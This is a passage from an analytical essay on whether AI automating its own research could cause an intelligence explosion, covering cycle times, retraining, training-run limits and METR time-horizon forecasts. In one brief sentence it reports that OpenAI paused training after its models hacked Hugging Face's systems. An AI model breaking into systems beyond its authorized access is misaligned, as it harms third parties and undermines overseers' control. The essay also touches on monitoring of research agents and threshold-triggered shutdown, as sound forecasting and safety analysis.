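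The figure for further training is the least certain, because companies rarely publish it. The figure for harnesses depends on whether the cycle includes testing. Ord gives a figure of seconds, and a model can rewrite a harness that quickly, but it has to try the new version on some tasks to find out whether it is better. If each task takes an hour, the test takes an hour too, even if the model runs hundreds of trials in parallel. This loop could therefore get slower as models take on longer tasks, unless they also work faster.

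Nobody has measured how much progress each loop contributes, but there are estimates for broader categories. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year over the past decade, investment in hardware 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms 3-fold. Together these multiply to about 11-fold a year. Measured in doublings, algorithms account for 45% of that growth, investment for 38%, and computing power per dollar for 17%. If algorithms improve 6-fold a year, a newer estimate that they also cite, the share of algorithms rises to 58%. *My picture of the present in AI* puts that share higher still, at perhaps 60% to 80% of all AI progress.

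The first three loops together might sustain between about half and four fifths of current progress without any new chips, until the methods that help only at larger scale stop working. Most of that progress probably depends on training new models since, as Ord argued, the gains from changing only the harness would soon run out. Further training can do more. Chan and colleagues suggest repeatedly improving the same model to avoid long training runs, though they don't know how far this can go. Ord warns that the gains from further training may level off in fields where no program can check the answers.

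The hardware loops are slow but not negligible. Computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, so it doubles about every 20 months. The total supply grows faster because companies keep buying more chips. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was doubling every nine months. But a rising supply doesn't mean that the cycle has become shorter, because the chips on sale today come from designs and factories that companies began years ago.

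### Training runs have been getting longer

Training time is the best-recorded part of the cycle, and it has been increasing. Epoch AI finds that training runs for notable models have lengthened 1.2-fold a year since 2010. One image-recognition network in its data took about four hours to train in 2011. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that runs for the largest models have lengthened faster, by 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would last a full year by around 2029, with a 90% interval from 2026 to 2036.

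Companies have chosen longer training runs because the same chips do twice as much training in twice the time. AI progress has been fast even while these runs, one of the main parts of the cycle, were getting longer. Each new model improved more on the last, partly because it trained for longer.

Release dates are a weaker guide to the cycle than the intervals between models inside a laboratory. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the closest look at those intervals. METR's researchers spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in July, another in August or September, and a third in September or October. That is a new model every month or two.

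But those models may not have been successive cycles. If each run took three months, the second began before the first model was finished, and the third began in June or July, when the first model was at best only just finished. The first model could have helped to fix problems during the third run, but it could hardly have helped with the months of research before that run. The completion dates are also consistent with much shorter runs, if the models shared a first stage of training and differed only in their later training.

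Experiments take up another part of the cycle, but the public figures cover the computing power they use, not the time they take. Epoch AI used the stock market filings of two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, to compare their spending on final training runs with their total computing costs for research and development. Companies catching up should need fewer experiments because they can learn from the leaders. MiniMax did devote a larger share to final runs, but Z.ai did not, and Epoch AI considers the three data points inconclusive.

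### How much of the research AI already does

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's research Claude performs. The index runs from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where AI works with no person involved. Anthropic put 26% of the work in August at level 4, where AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that this share was less than 1% in February. By August, more than 90% of the work was at or above level 3, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction. None of the measured work had reached level 5.

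AI does an even larger share of the coding. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, and Anthropic has since put it above 90%. OpenAI told them that practically every part of the company uses AI assistance, and that agents that run code help train, evaluate and secure its future models. OpenAI aims to have, by March 2028, an AI researcher that can advance deep learning. GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can complete in hours or days.

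AI does worse when it has to supply the main idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which models tried to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the researchers' method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best attempt achieved 15% of that method's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing time. The test involved further training, one of the faster loops in the table, so the wait for a three-month run does not explain the result.

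*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a similar failure. Agents had six days to work on two open research questions, and the researchers who had originally studied those questions rejected both of the resulting papers. Models are improving at smaller decisions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports an experiment in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. Better choices could shorten a project by avoiding unproductive experiments.

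### Faster progress is not the same as a shorter cycle

METR estimates that Anthropic's models' scores on an index combining many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. If that is right, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before, and AI multiplied that speed by 1.6.

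These figures are higher than earlier ones. *My picture of the present in AI*, which predates METR's report, estimated that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because research also depends on other work and on computing power. Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR later concluded that Anthropic's public August report had understated the acceleration.

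There are several reasons to be cautious about the 1.9 figure. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. Finally, a jump in ability can have causes other than help from AI. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examines the unusually large advance with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic confidently attributed to human research.

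Even if the pace has doubled, the cycle may not have become shorter, because METR's index would show the same rise if each cycle took as long as before but added twice as much.

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains in their own work. In informal polls, users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and individual productivity is different from the company's. But a 12-fold gain for individuals could still shorten the cycle only modestly. Suppose that a new model takes six months: two months of design and coding, one month of waiting for experiments, and three months of training. If AI makes the design and coding 12 times as fast, those two months shrink to five days, but the whole cycle still takes more than four months, which is only 1.4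 times as fast as before.

From there, automating the rest of the design and coding would save at most five more days. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi extends the automation figures and writes that, on a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. Even if that is correct, a cycle could still take four months unless the automated researchers also found ways to shorten training and experiments.

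### Would companies want shorter runs?

AI companies would have a good reason to keep training runs short. A company that starts training today commits itself to today's methods, while a rival that starts later can use better ones. Epoch AI therefore expects a limit on the length of training runs, because a run that is too long would be overtaken by one that starts later.

The best length for a training run gets shorter as algorithms improve faster. Suppose a company has a fixed stock of chips and wants the best model by a certain date. A longer run does more training, but it has to start earlier, with worse algorithms. If the efficiency of algorithms grows at a continuous rate g, the best length is 1/g. If efficiency triples every year, g is about 1.1 and the best run takes about 11 months. It would take five and a half months if software progress were twice as fast, 33 days if it were ten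 times as fast, and a little over three days if it were a hundred times as fast.

So the trend towards longer training runs could reverse during an acceleration, and the best length would keep shrinking for as long as progress kept speeding up. Competition alone would set no minimum, so any minimum has to come from how training, research and manufacturing work.

### What sets the minimum

A model learns in steps, and in each step the chips process a batch of examples and use the results to adjust the model's weights. The next step starts from the adjusted weights, so it cannot begin until the previous one has finished. A run of a million eight-second steps would take 93 days. If extra chips cut each step to one second, the run would take under 12 days. Developers can also use larger batches and take fewer steps, but beyond a certain batch size, the model learns little more per step.

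Adding chips speeds up a training run less and less, because the chips have to exchange results. A signal also has to pass through the model's layers in order and then back again. Suppose the model has 100 layers, and each needs two exchanges on the way forward and two on the way back, at 10 microseconds per exchange. These delays add up to 4 milliseconds per step, so a run of a million steps would take at least 67 minutes, even with unlimited chips.

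In *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024), Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph estimated how much computation could fit into a three-month training run. Above about 10²⁸ operations, a hundred times the largest run at that time, chips would waste much of their capacity waiting for data. Above about 10³¹, the run would not be feasible. Larger batches or models with fewer layers could raise both limits. They did not estimate how short a given run could be, but their result implies that the largest runs of 2024 could have finished well inside three months if their developers had had enough chips.

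Cutting a 90-day training run to one day takes at least 90 times as many chips, or a method that needs one ninetieth of the computation. In a software intelligence explosion the stock of chips is fixed, so companies would need the better method. If algorithms improve 3-fold a year, training a model of today's ability on the same chips would take 30 days after one year, 10 days after two, and just over one day after four. A better model needs more training, which uses up some of that gain. For the next few cycles, the amount of computation therefore limits training speed much more than delays in communication between chips.

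A series of experiments also has a minimum length, because some experiments depend on the results of others. If a new method takes ten experiments in sequence and each runs for three days, developing it takes a month. Researchers can shorten the sequence by guessing better, or shorten each experiment by using smaller models, at the risk that the result doesn't hold for large ones. METR saw no sign that a shortage of computing power for experiments would stop progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. The finding also doesn't show that cycles will get shorter, since progress can continue without that.

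Testing before release delays public access to a model more than it delays the research loop. The productivity gains that METR describes came from unreleased models that Anthropic's staff were already using. Automatic oversight also adds little delay, since a monitor checks every action by Anthropic's research agents before they carry it out, usually within seconds. Oversight can be this quick because people see so few of the results. The agents made more than a billion decisions in August, while the system that reviews their work afterwards sends people about 50 cases a week.

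A problem can still stop the loop for much longer. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that OpenAI paused some of its training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Governments or companies could also deliberately set a minimum cycle time. Ord mentions enforced pauses at certain levels of capability as one possible restriction. If every new model had to undergo a week of tests before it could do any research, that loop could complete at most 52 cycles a year, however good the models became. The rule would not limit changes to harnesses unless it covered them too.

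The slowest loops also have the minimum times that are hardest to reduce. AI might cut the design of a chip to days, but making it would still take months, because the factory has to carry out hundreds of processing steps in sequence. A new manufacturing process also needs new machines, which have to be built and installed before it can produce any chips. Ord expects that AI could shorten each loop by a substantial factor, but he gives no minimum time for any of them.

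## Does retraining each new model stop the acceleration?

A company usually has to train a new model to benefit from a better training method, and training a leading model takes about three months. If training always took that long, progress could not get much faster than one new model a quarter, however quickly automated researchers had ideas. Tom Davidson concluded in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that retraining would slow an explosion but not block it, because better methods can also shorten training. Forethought published the analysis as a rough research note, with less confidence than usual in the methods and conclusions.

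### Five doublings become six

Leaving out retraining, Davidson roughly estimates that the efficiency of AI software has to double five times before the pace of software progress doubles, though he thinks the number could be as low as two or higher than ten. In the power-law equation, five doublings correspond to a feedback exponent p of 1.2, or to returns to research of 1.25 if λ is 1.

He then adds retraining as a separate step. AI researchers first improve the software and then train a new model with it, so halving the length of the whole cycle requires halving both steps. Five doublings of software efficiency make the research twice as fast, and a sixth halves the training time. A method that is twice as efficient can train an equally good model with half the computation, so the run finishes in half the time on the same chips. The company uses the sixth doubling to shorten the run instead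 of improving the model.

Suppose a new model takes twelve months of research and three months of training, which fits Davidson's estimate that companies release leading models one to two years apart. The 15-month cycle falls to 7.5 months after six doublings, under four months after twelve, and about four weeks after 24. If the company instead put every gain into better models, training would always take three months. After 20 doublings, the research would take only three weeks, but the cycle would still last almost four months.

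The extra doubling matters more when progress would otherwise accelerate quickly. In the power-law model, for a given current growth rate, the time left before the singularity is proportional to the number of doublings needed to double the pace. Going from five doublings to six therefore adds 20% to the time left.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace, without retraining | With retraining | Extra time to infinity |
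|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 100% |
| 2 | 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 6 | 20% |
| 10 | 11 | 10% |

Yudkowsky's four-year series belongs in the top row, so retraining would halve its acceleration. But retraining can't turn acceleration into a slowdown in this analysis, because if the pace doubles after some finite number of doublings without retraining, it takes only one more doubling with retraining.

### Why the spreadsheets give a longer delay

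Davidson also built two spreadsheet models, which gave much longer delays. In both, a company has just used 10²⁹ operations over 100 days to train a system that can do all AI research. It then uses the same chips to improve that system. In the model without retraining, every better algorithm immediately makes the AI workforce more productive. In the model with retraining, the company uses half the chips to search for better algorithms and the other half to keep training the system. The system's productivity rises in proportion to its total training, and each operation adds more to that total as the algorithms improve.

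The models with and without retraining start at the same pace of research, about ten times today's. In the main comparison, the AI workforce would take 35 days to double software efficiency if the workforce stayed at its initial size. Software efficiency becomes infinite in both models, after about 5 months without retraining and 16 months with it. The table gives the results for other assumptions, including a first training run of only 30 days.

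| Software doublings needed to double the pace | First doubling with a fixed workforce (months) | Months to infinity, no retraining | With a 100-day first run | With a 30-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 1.4 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 3 | 10 | – |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long if the first training run lasts 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasts 30. The ratios hardly change from row to row, so these models don't reproduce the earlier finding that retraining slows aggressive scenarios proportionally more. Measured in months, the delay is shortest in the aggressive scenarios. With a 100-day first run, it is about three months in the bottom row and 19 in the top row.

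Davidson concludes from these results that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months of full automation. He allows that it might if training runs have already become much shorter by then, or if improvements that need no retraining turn out to be large.

The two methods disagree because they make different assumptions about when training gets shorter. The six-doublings calculation assumes that companies shorten their runs gradually as progress speeds up. By the time progress is ten times as fast as today, a run that used to take 100 days would take about ten. The spreadsheets assume that progress is already ten times as fast at the start, but that the first run still takes 100 days. That would be realistic if full automation arrived suddenly, before companies had a reason to shorten their runs.

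Epoch AI found that training runs have been getting longer, which makes the longer delays more plausible. But this is weak evidence about what companies would do in an explosion, when they would have much more reason to finish runs early.

### Continual training and starting again

Davidson's model with retraining is still a smooth one, because nobody in it ever waits for a run to finish. Each day of training makes the AI workforce slightly more productive on the same day. The length of the first run matters only because 100 days' worth of training is a lot to add to. In his table, the system's total effective training is 1.6 times its starting level after 60 days, 2.5 times after 100 and 13 times after 200. (His text describes a hundredfold increase by day 200, which doesn't match.)

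Ege Erdil made a version of the model in which the company has to train each new AI model from scratch. Davidson mentions this version without discussing its results, but a simple example shows how retraining slows progress. Suppose an AI model has had 100 days of training when researchers find a method that is four times as efficient. If half as many chips are now available for training, each day adds as much as two of the old days did. If the company continues to train the existing model, it improves from the first day and doubles its effective training in 50 days. A new model takes 50 days to catch up with the old one and 100 days to reach twice its effective training.

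Retraining from scratch takes little time after a large enough improvement. If the new method were 100 times as efficient, one day of training would replace the original 100. Retraining causes the most delay when improvements are small and frequent, as they would be late in an intelligence explosion if each doubling took only days.

Continual training also works only if new methods can be applied to an existing model. Better training data can help an existing model, but a new architecture may need new weights. For this reason, Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* bases its calculation of how long a run should last partly on whether developers can upgrade their software during the run.

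Davidson's continual version can reach infinity because its feedback has no minimum delay. Retraining each model from scratch would add a minimum delay, unless training runs could keep getting shorter without limit.

### A worked example with a one-week minimum

Eth and Davidson argue that if each run can be somewhat faster than the last, training runs "could eventually approach zero duration". Taken literally, that condition is not enough. Runs of 90, 60, 45 and 37.5 days, each closing half the remaining gap to 30 days, keep getting shorter but never take less than 30 days. Even run times that approach zero can shrink too slowly to produce a singularity, as Ord's theorem shows.

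Davidson's six-doublings calculation avoids both problems because it shortens every cycle by the same percentage. Suppose the first cycle takes three months, each cycle doubles software efficiency, and six doublings halve the cycle time. Each cycle then takes 89% as long as the one before. The total in months is

3 + 2.67 + 2.38 + … = 3/(1 − 0.891) ≈ 27.5.

This loop has a singularity even though every cycle includes a full retraining, because infinitely many cycles fit into 27.5 months and each doubles the level of software. Davidson and Ord agree on the mathematics but differ over how much weight to give the end of the series, where a cycle takes hours, then seconds, then less. Ord expects training times to reach a limit that no further improvement can reduce, and Davidson himself says that in reality capabilities would hit other limits before becoming infinite.

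Suppose that no cycle can take less than a week. Cycles shrink to about that length after 22 cycles, a little over 25 months from the start. Software is then about 4 million times as efficient as it was. A factor of 13 of that gain has gone into shortening the cycles, which leaves a factor of about 330,000 for better models. If each cycle still doubles software efficiency, it then doubles every week. By the date when efficiency would have become infinite without the one-week minimum, software is about 2 billion times as efficient as it was at the start.

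The two versions look the same for the first 25 months. The minimum cycle time prevents a singularity but leaves most of the acceleration in place. A longer minimum would have much more effect. If no cycle could take less than a month, cycles would stop getting shorter after nine cycles and about 18 months, when software would be only about 500 times better than at the start.

The example also assumes that each cycle still adds one doubling after cycles reach their minimum length. If the minimum applied only to training, automated researchers might keep getting faster and find several doublings' worth of improvements for each weekly model, and growth would then continue to accelerate.

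### Can companies keep trading better models for shorter runs?

Davidson warns that retraining could slow an explosion much more if companies can't run enough of the training in parallel. Whether they can depends on the kind of improvement they find. Halving the number of steps a model needs to learn halves the length of the run, but reducing the computation in each step helps only until the chips spend most of the step waiting for one another. In the earlier example of a million-step run, those waits set a minimum of 67 minutes. The run starts at 93 days, so reaching that minimum would take 11 halvings, or 66 doublings of software if one in six goes into speed. On those figures, something else would stop the cycle from shrinking first, such as the time experiments take.

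Another simplification makes Davidson's estimate slightly too pessimistic. He treats research and training as strictly sequential, though he notes that researchers can keep working while the next model trains. If 12 months of research and three months of training overlapped completely, the company would have a new model every 12 months instead of every 15. But with a fixed stock of chips, the experiments and the training run would have to share them. The overlap would also shorten the feedback loop by less than it shortened the wait between models.

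AI companies can choose how much of each gain to put into speed. In Eth and Davidson's example, a company uses a 30-fold improvement in training efficiency to make runs 3 times as fast and puts the remaining factor of 10 into larger models. A two-month run would then take 20 days. This split puts about a third of the doublings into speed, twice the share in the six-doublings calculation. If one doubling in six went into speed, the same improvement would make runs 1.8 times as fast and leave a factor of 17 for better models.

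Until now, developers have mostly preferred better models. Eth and Davidson contrast GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was mainly a cheaper and faster GPT-3.5, with GPT-4, which was mainly a more capable successor, and observe that developers get much more excited about releases like GPT-4. The kind of explosion Davidson describes would require companies to choose speed repeatedly, even though they could get a more capable model each time by waiting.

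Shorter runs on the same chips also use less computation. By the time cycles in the worked example take a week, a training run uses a thirteenth as many operations as the first one. The calculation assumes that the efficiency gain persists as runs get smaller, but part of it might disappear, because some methods work well only in very large runs.

The need for data could also slow the loop. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that the loop can continue without ever larger amounts of data, because software progress consists of getting the same abilities from less computation and less data. But the loop does need better data. Companies currently get it by paying experts to demonstrate how they do their work and by having AI systems reproduce software that people have written. These sources stop being useful once AI systems are better than the people,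 and the systems then have to produce better data themselves. Forethought expects this to slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it, because reinforcement learning can already generate better-than-human data.

But generating data by practice takes time, and that time may not fall as fast as the computation required. If a model learns from 100 successive rounds of practice on tasks that take it six hours each, the practice lasts 25 days, even if updating the model between rounds is instant. A method that halved the computation needed for each update wouldn't shorten the practice. To shorten it, the company would need models that worked faster or learned as much from fewer rounds.

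### Improvements that need no retraining

A company could avoid some of these delays by improving models it has already trained. Davidson's spreadsheet without retraining is meant to cover gains from better prompts, better use of tools and quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to make it run faster. If these gains could provide all the progress, the explosion in his main example would take 5 months instead of 16. Eth and Davidson also suggest short rounds of fine-tuning and, more speculatively, new ways to modify parts of an existing model. They expect companies to look much harder for such methods if training runs become the bottleneck.

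Single innovations of this type have sometimes produced large gains. Eth and Davidson cite an earlier analysis of language models in which one improvement made after training often raised performance in a particular field as much as a 5-fold increase in training computation would, and occasionally as much as an increase of about 100-fold. A 100-fold gain is 6.6 doublings, whereas the first six cycles in the worked example take almost 14 months to deliver a 64-fold gain. However, an innovation that makes a model much better at mathematics may do little to improve its judgement about which experiments to run, and a company can adopt each innovation only once.

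Eth and Davidson report that Anthropic informally estimated the gains from enhancements made after the main training run as equivalent to a threefold increase in training computation each year. Anthropic cited a similar figure, 2.8-fold a year, for better training algorithms. By these estimates, about half of software progress came from the enhancements.

More recent evidence is mixed. Anthropic finished three models in quick succession in 2026, which would be an impressive example of fast improvement through further training if they shared a first stage of training. But models did poorly when Epoch AI asked them to invent a new method of further training. Further training is also saving less time than it did. Eth and Davidson noted in 2025 that fine-tuning was getting longer and more important for developing new abilities, and a month of reinforcement learning delays a new model as much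 as a month of initial training.

These improvements could sustain an explosion by themselves only if their own r were above 1. Eth and Davidson treat them as multiplying the gains from better training, so the two values of r add up. If the total is 1.25, as in Davidson's central case, and each source supplies half, improvements without retraining have an r of only about 0.63. They would therefore come more and more slowly until the company trained a new model. For them to accelerate without new models, with the same even split, the total would have to be above 2. With λ at 1, fewer than two doublings of software would then double the pace, which is outside the range that Davidson considers most likely.

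Even if r rose above 1, it would have to stay there for the acceleration to continue. Changes to the harness would probably run out soon, as Ord argued, and the same may be true of quantization, since the memory each weight uses can't fall below zero. Between training runs, a company might therefore make quick gains for a few weeks, then slow down until the next model allows another burst.

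## Can measurements show whether a singularity is coming?

The apparent shape of growth in AI can depend on the scale used to measure it. Ord points out that a chess program's Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one, so a program that gains 50 points a year improves its odds against a fixed opponent by a third every year. This growth is exponential, though people sometimes say that chess programs improve linearly because their Elo ratings rise by a fairly steady number of points.

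If a quantity goes to infinity on some date, so does its logarithm, so this change of scale preserves a singularity. But the logarithm is still small just before that date, which makes the singularity harder to see coming. On the hyperbola A = 1/(1 − t), with t in years, A is about 8,800 one hour before the end and 32 million one second before, while its base-10 logarithm is only 3.9 and 7.5. Ord calls two measures "similar" if neither can grow without bound unless the other does too. Growth can be exponential on one measure and not on a similar one, but a singularity on one always appears on the other.

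The value of the feedback exponent p depends on the scale used to measure A. If dA/dt = A^1.5, for example, A^2 reaches infinity on the same date as A, but its exponent is 1.25. An estimate of p therefore means little without a description of what A measures.

### When a time horizon becomes infinite

Some measures can go to infinity while ability stays finite. Ord gives the example of the time between failures, which becomes infinite when a system stops making mistakes. Ord notes that METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, behaves similarly.

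Suppose an AI agent makes a fatal mistake on average once every ten hours of work. Its time horizon is about 7 hours. If its error rate, initially 0.1 per hour, falls by 0.01 every month, the time horizon is 14 hours after five months, 69 hours after nine, and infinite after ten. The time horizon follows an exact hyperbola, even though the error rate falls by the same amount each month.

Real models fit a constant error rate only roughly. If the rate were constant, the task length for 50% success would be about three times the length for 80% success. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR figures for GPT-5 of 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%, a ratio of more than five.

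An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the benchmark, but Ord warns that such a system might still lack creativity or the ability to learn as it works. Ord also warns that gains may level off on work that no program can check, and METR's latest tests included some work of this kind. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations is part of AI research, so time horizons on checkable tasks could become extremely long while research still had to wait for people.

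### Forecasts in which each doubling takes less time

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", in a passage quoted by Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*. The group's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, drew on a forecast that gave substantial weight to a super-exponential curve, on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4 months, the total in months is

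4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40.

The forecasters were estimating when an AI system could code as well as the best human engineers, which requires a long time horizon but not an infinite one. On this curve, though, the longer the required horizon, the less its exact length affects the date. The time horizon reaches about 9,000 times its starting level after 30 months and 3.8 million times after 36, so a requirement about 400 times as long adds only six months.

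The writer titotal argued in a detailed June 2025 critique that the forecasters had neither good theoretical reasons for this curve nor data that supported it. Another objection was that present abilities hardly affected the result. In the sum above, the date of infinity would be the same if today's time horizon were a thousandth as long and the first doubling still took 4 months.

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the forecast, acknowledged some errors and revised the model, but he defended the super-exponential curve. He argued that an AI system able to do everything a person can would succeed at tasks of any length, so its time horizon would be infinite. If such a system ever arrives, the time horizon must go to infinity at a finite date, which an exponential curve never does. The forecasters also suggested that extending a long project takes fewer new skills than extending a short one.

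The argument for an infinite time horizon is correct for this measure, but it doesn't provide a date or show that each doubling now takes 10% less time than the last. A time horizon that becomes infinite for this reason means only that AI has reached human-level reliability, which is a finite level of ability. Reaching that level doesn't require infinitely many cycles of improvement, so Ord's theorem doesn't rule it out.

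The group's successor model, the *AI Futures Model* (2026), by Lifland and three colleagues, relates the time horizon to "effective compute", which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. Each doubling of the time horizon can require less growth in effective compute than the last, by a fixed percentage. The date also depends on how quickly effective compute grows, which depends in turn on how much AI speeds up research.

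### The trend in late 2026

METR's estimates depend on which tasks it uses. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) revised the set of tasks, which shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, while the estimate since 2019 stayed at about 196 days. *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts growth since 2024 at about tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months. Its author expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large part of computing budgets.

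Progress had not slowed by November 2026, when METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is still around 3.6 months. This is faster than some specialists expected. In January, a forecaster who now works at METR predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. A month later, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she called her forecasts much too conservative.

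A constant doubling time means exponential growth, but these data also fit a curve that reaches infinity in finite time. The table starts from a time horizon of 3 hours, which *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives for GPT-5 in August 2025.

| Months after August 2025 | Doubling every 3.6 months | First doubling takes 4 months, each later one 10% less |
|---|---|---|
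| 0 | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| 13 | 37 hours | 40 hours |
| 20 | 140 hours | 290 hours |
| 28 | 660 hours | 8,300 hours |
| 36 | 3,100 hours | 11 million hours |
| 40 | 6,600 hours | infinite |

GPT-6 Astra appeared in September 2026, 13 months after the start, and its result of a working week is consistent with both columns. On the accelerating curve, the doubling time has fallen from 4 months to 2.7 by then, but it averages 3.5 months over the period, almost the same as the reported figure.

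Measurement error is larger than the difference between the two curves in the table. Lee reports that METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. If the true figure was 12 hours, the doubling time rose from 3 months before the release to 4 months after it, a slight slowdown. If it was 5 hours, the doubling time fell from about 8 months to 2.3, a sharp acceleration. If it was 66 hours, GPT-6 Astra has a shorter time horizon than its predecessor. The top of the interval is 13 times the bottom, and the curves don't differ by that much until a year before one of them reaches infinity.

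Harder tasks can narrow the interval, and METR has added some. But it has only estimated how long people would take on them, because timing experts on projects that last weeks is slow and expensive.

People comparing AI progress with *AI 2027* have also reached opposite conclusions. In August 2025, a commenter on tdo's post noted that the scenario's super-exponential line put the 80% time horizon at four hours by the end of the year, nearly ten times GPT-5's figure, and considered this strong evidence against it. In November 2026, thezvi judged progress at Anthropic to be several months ahead of the scenario. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the scenario greatly overestimates what AI can do in real research.

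thezvi relies on METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast on benchmarks as before, whereas Naam uses OpenAI's data on work inside the company. In that data, the 80% time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or extrapolations from METR's data implied. Benchmarks can make progress look faster than it is in real work. Witkin lists some of METR's own caveats about its original tasks: a program can score them all, none involves other agents, and very few punish mistakes. Data on real research is the better guide to the feedback loop, though a few months of it from one company can't establish a trend.

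Even the evidence from Anthropic depends on which models are included. thezvi notes that the public models alone could fit a nearly constant rate of progress with one jump at Claude Mythos. Adding unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from 1.7 to 1.9. Infobae reports that METR gives a range of 1.3 to 3 after allowing for other uncertainties.

Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the evidence as a line of test scores that suddenly becomes about twice as steep around October 2025. If equal steps in score represent equal percentage gains in ability, a straight line means exponential growth, and a single bend means a switch to faster exponential growth. A finite-time singularity would require the line to keep getting steeper.

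### Why no finite record settles the question

Ord imagines a measure of intelligence that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next, and 30% the month after. If the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points, the measure grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It reaches about 1,300 times its starting level after a year and stays finite at every date. Fitting a power-law model to the same three months would instead suggest hyperbolic growth.

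Those three months could also be the beginning of a singular curve. The blow-up condition depends on the total time that all future growth will take, and the Zeno condition depends on the total length of all future cycles. Measurements cover only the first part of either total. Whatever they show, the rest could be finite or infinite unless a theory determines how the curve continues.

Anbar Jafari and colleagues are more optimistic about measurement. They propose that AI developers log capability over time and plot the logarithm of its rate of improvement against the logarithm of its level. The slope over a moving window estimates the feedback exponent, p. They would let a developer certify safety when the test gives a safe result, escalate as the margin shrinks, and shut systems down automatically if p crosses a threshold. As a check, they would repeat the estimate with a separate set of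 benchmarks.

On Ord's curve, this test would give a false alarm. The slope is 2.1 after three months, higher than the slope of 2 for dA/dt = A², yet the curve has no singularity. The slope falls to 1.3 after six months and 1.07 after a year, approaching 1 without reaching it. Ord recommends watching how p changes, which is more informative here than its value. He treats a value above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion and a value below 1 as limited evidence against one.

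The test can also miss a real singularity. The estimated exponent depends on how the measure is rescaled, contrary to what Anbar Jafari and colleagues claim, and even moving the zero point changes it. Their standard scale sets capability to zero on a reference date. Suppose that A follows the hyperbola dA/dt = A² from a starting level of 1, and a developer records the gain since the start, A − 1. The measured slope begins near 0 and stays below 1 until A has doubled, so the test would give a safe result for the first half of the time to the singularity. The problem is smaller for computational efficiency, which has a natural zero, than for benchmark scores, which generally don't.

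### When population was due to become infinite

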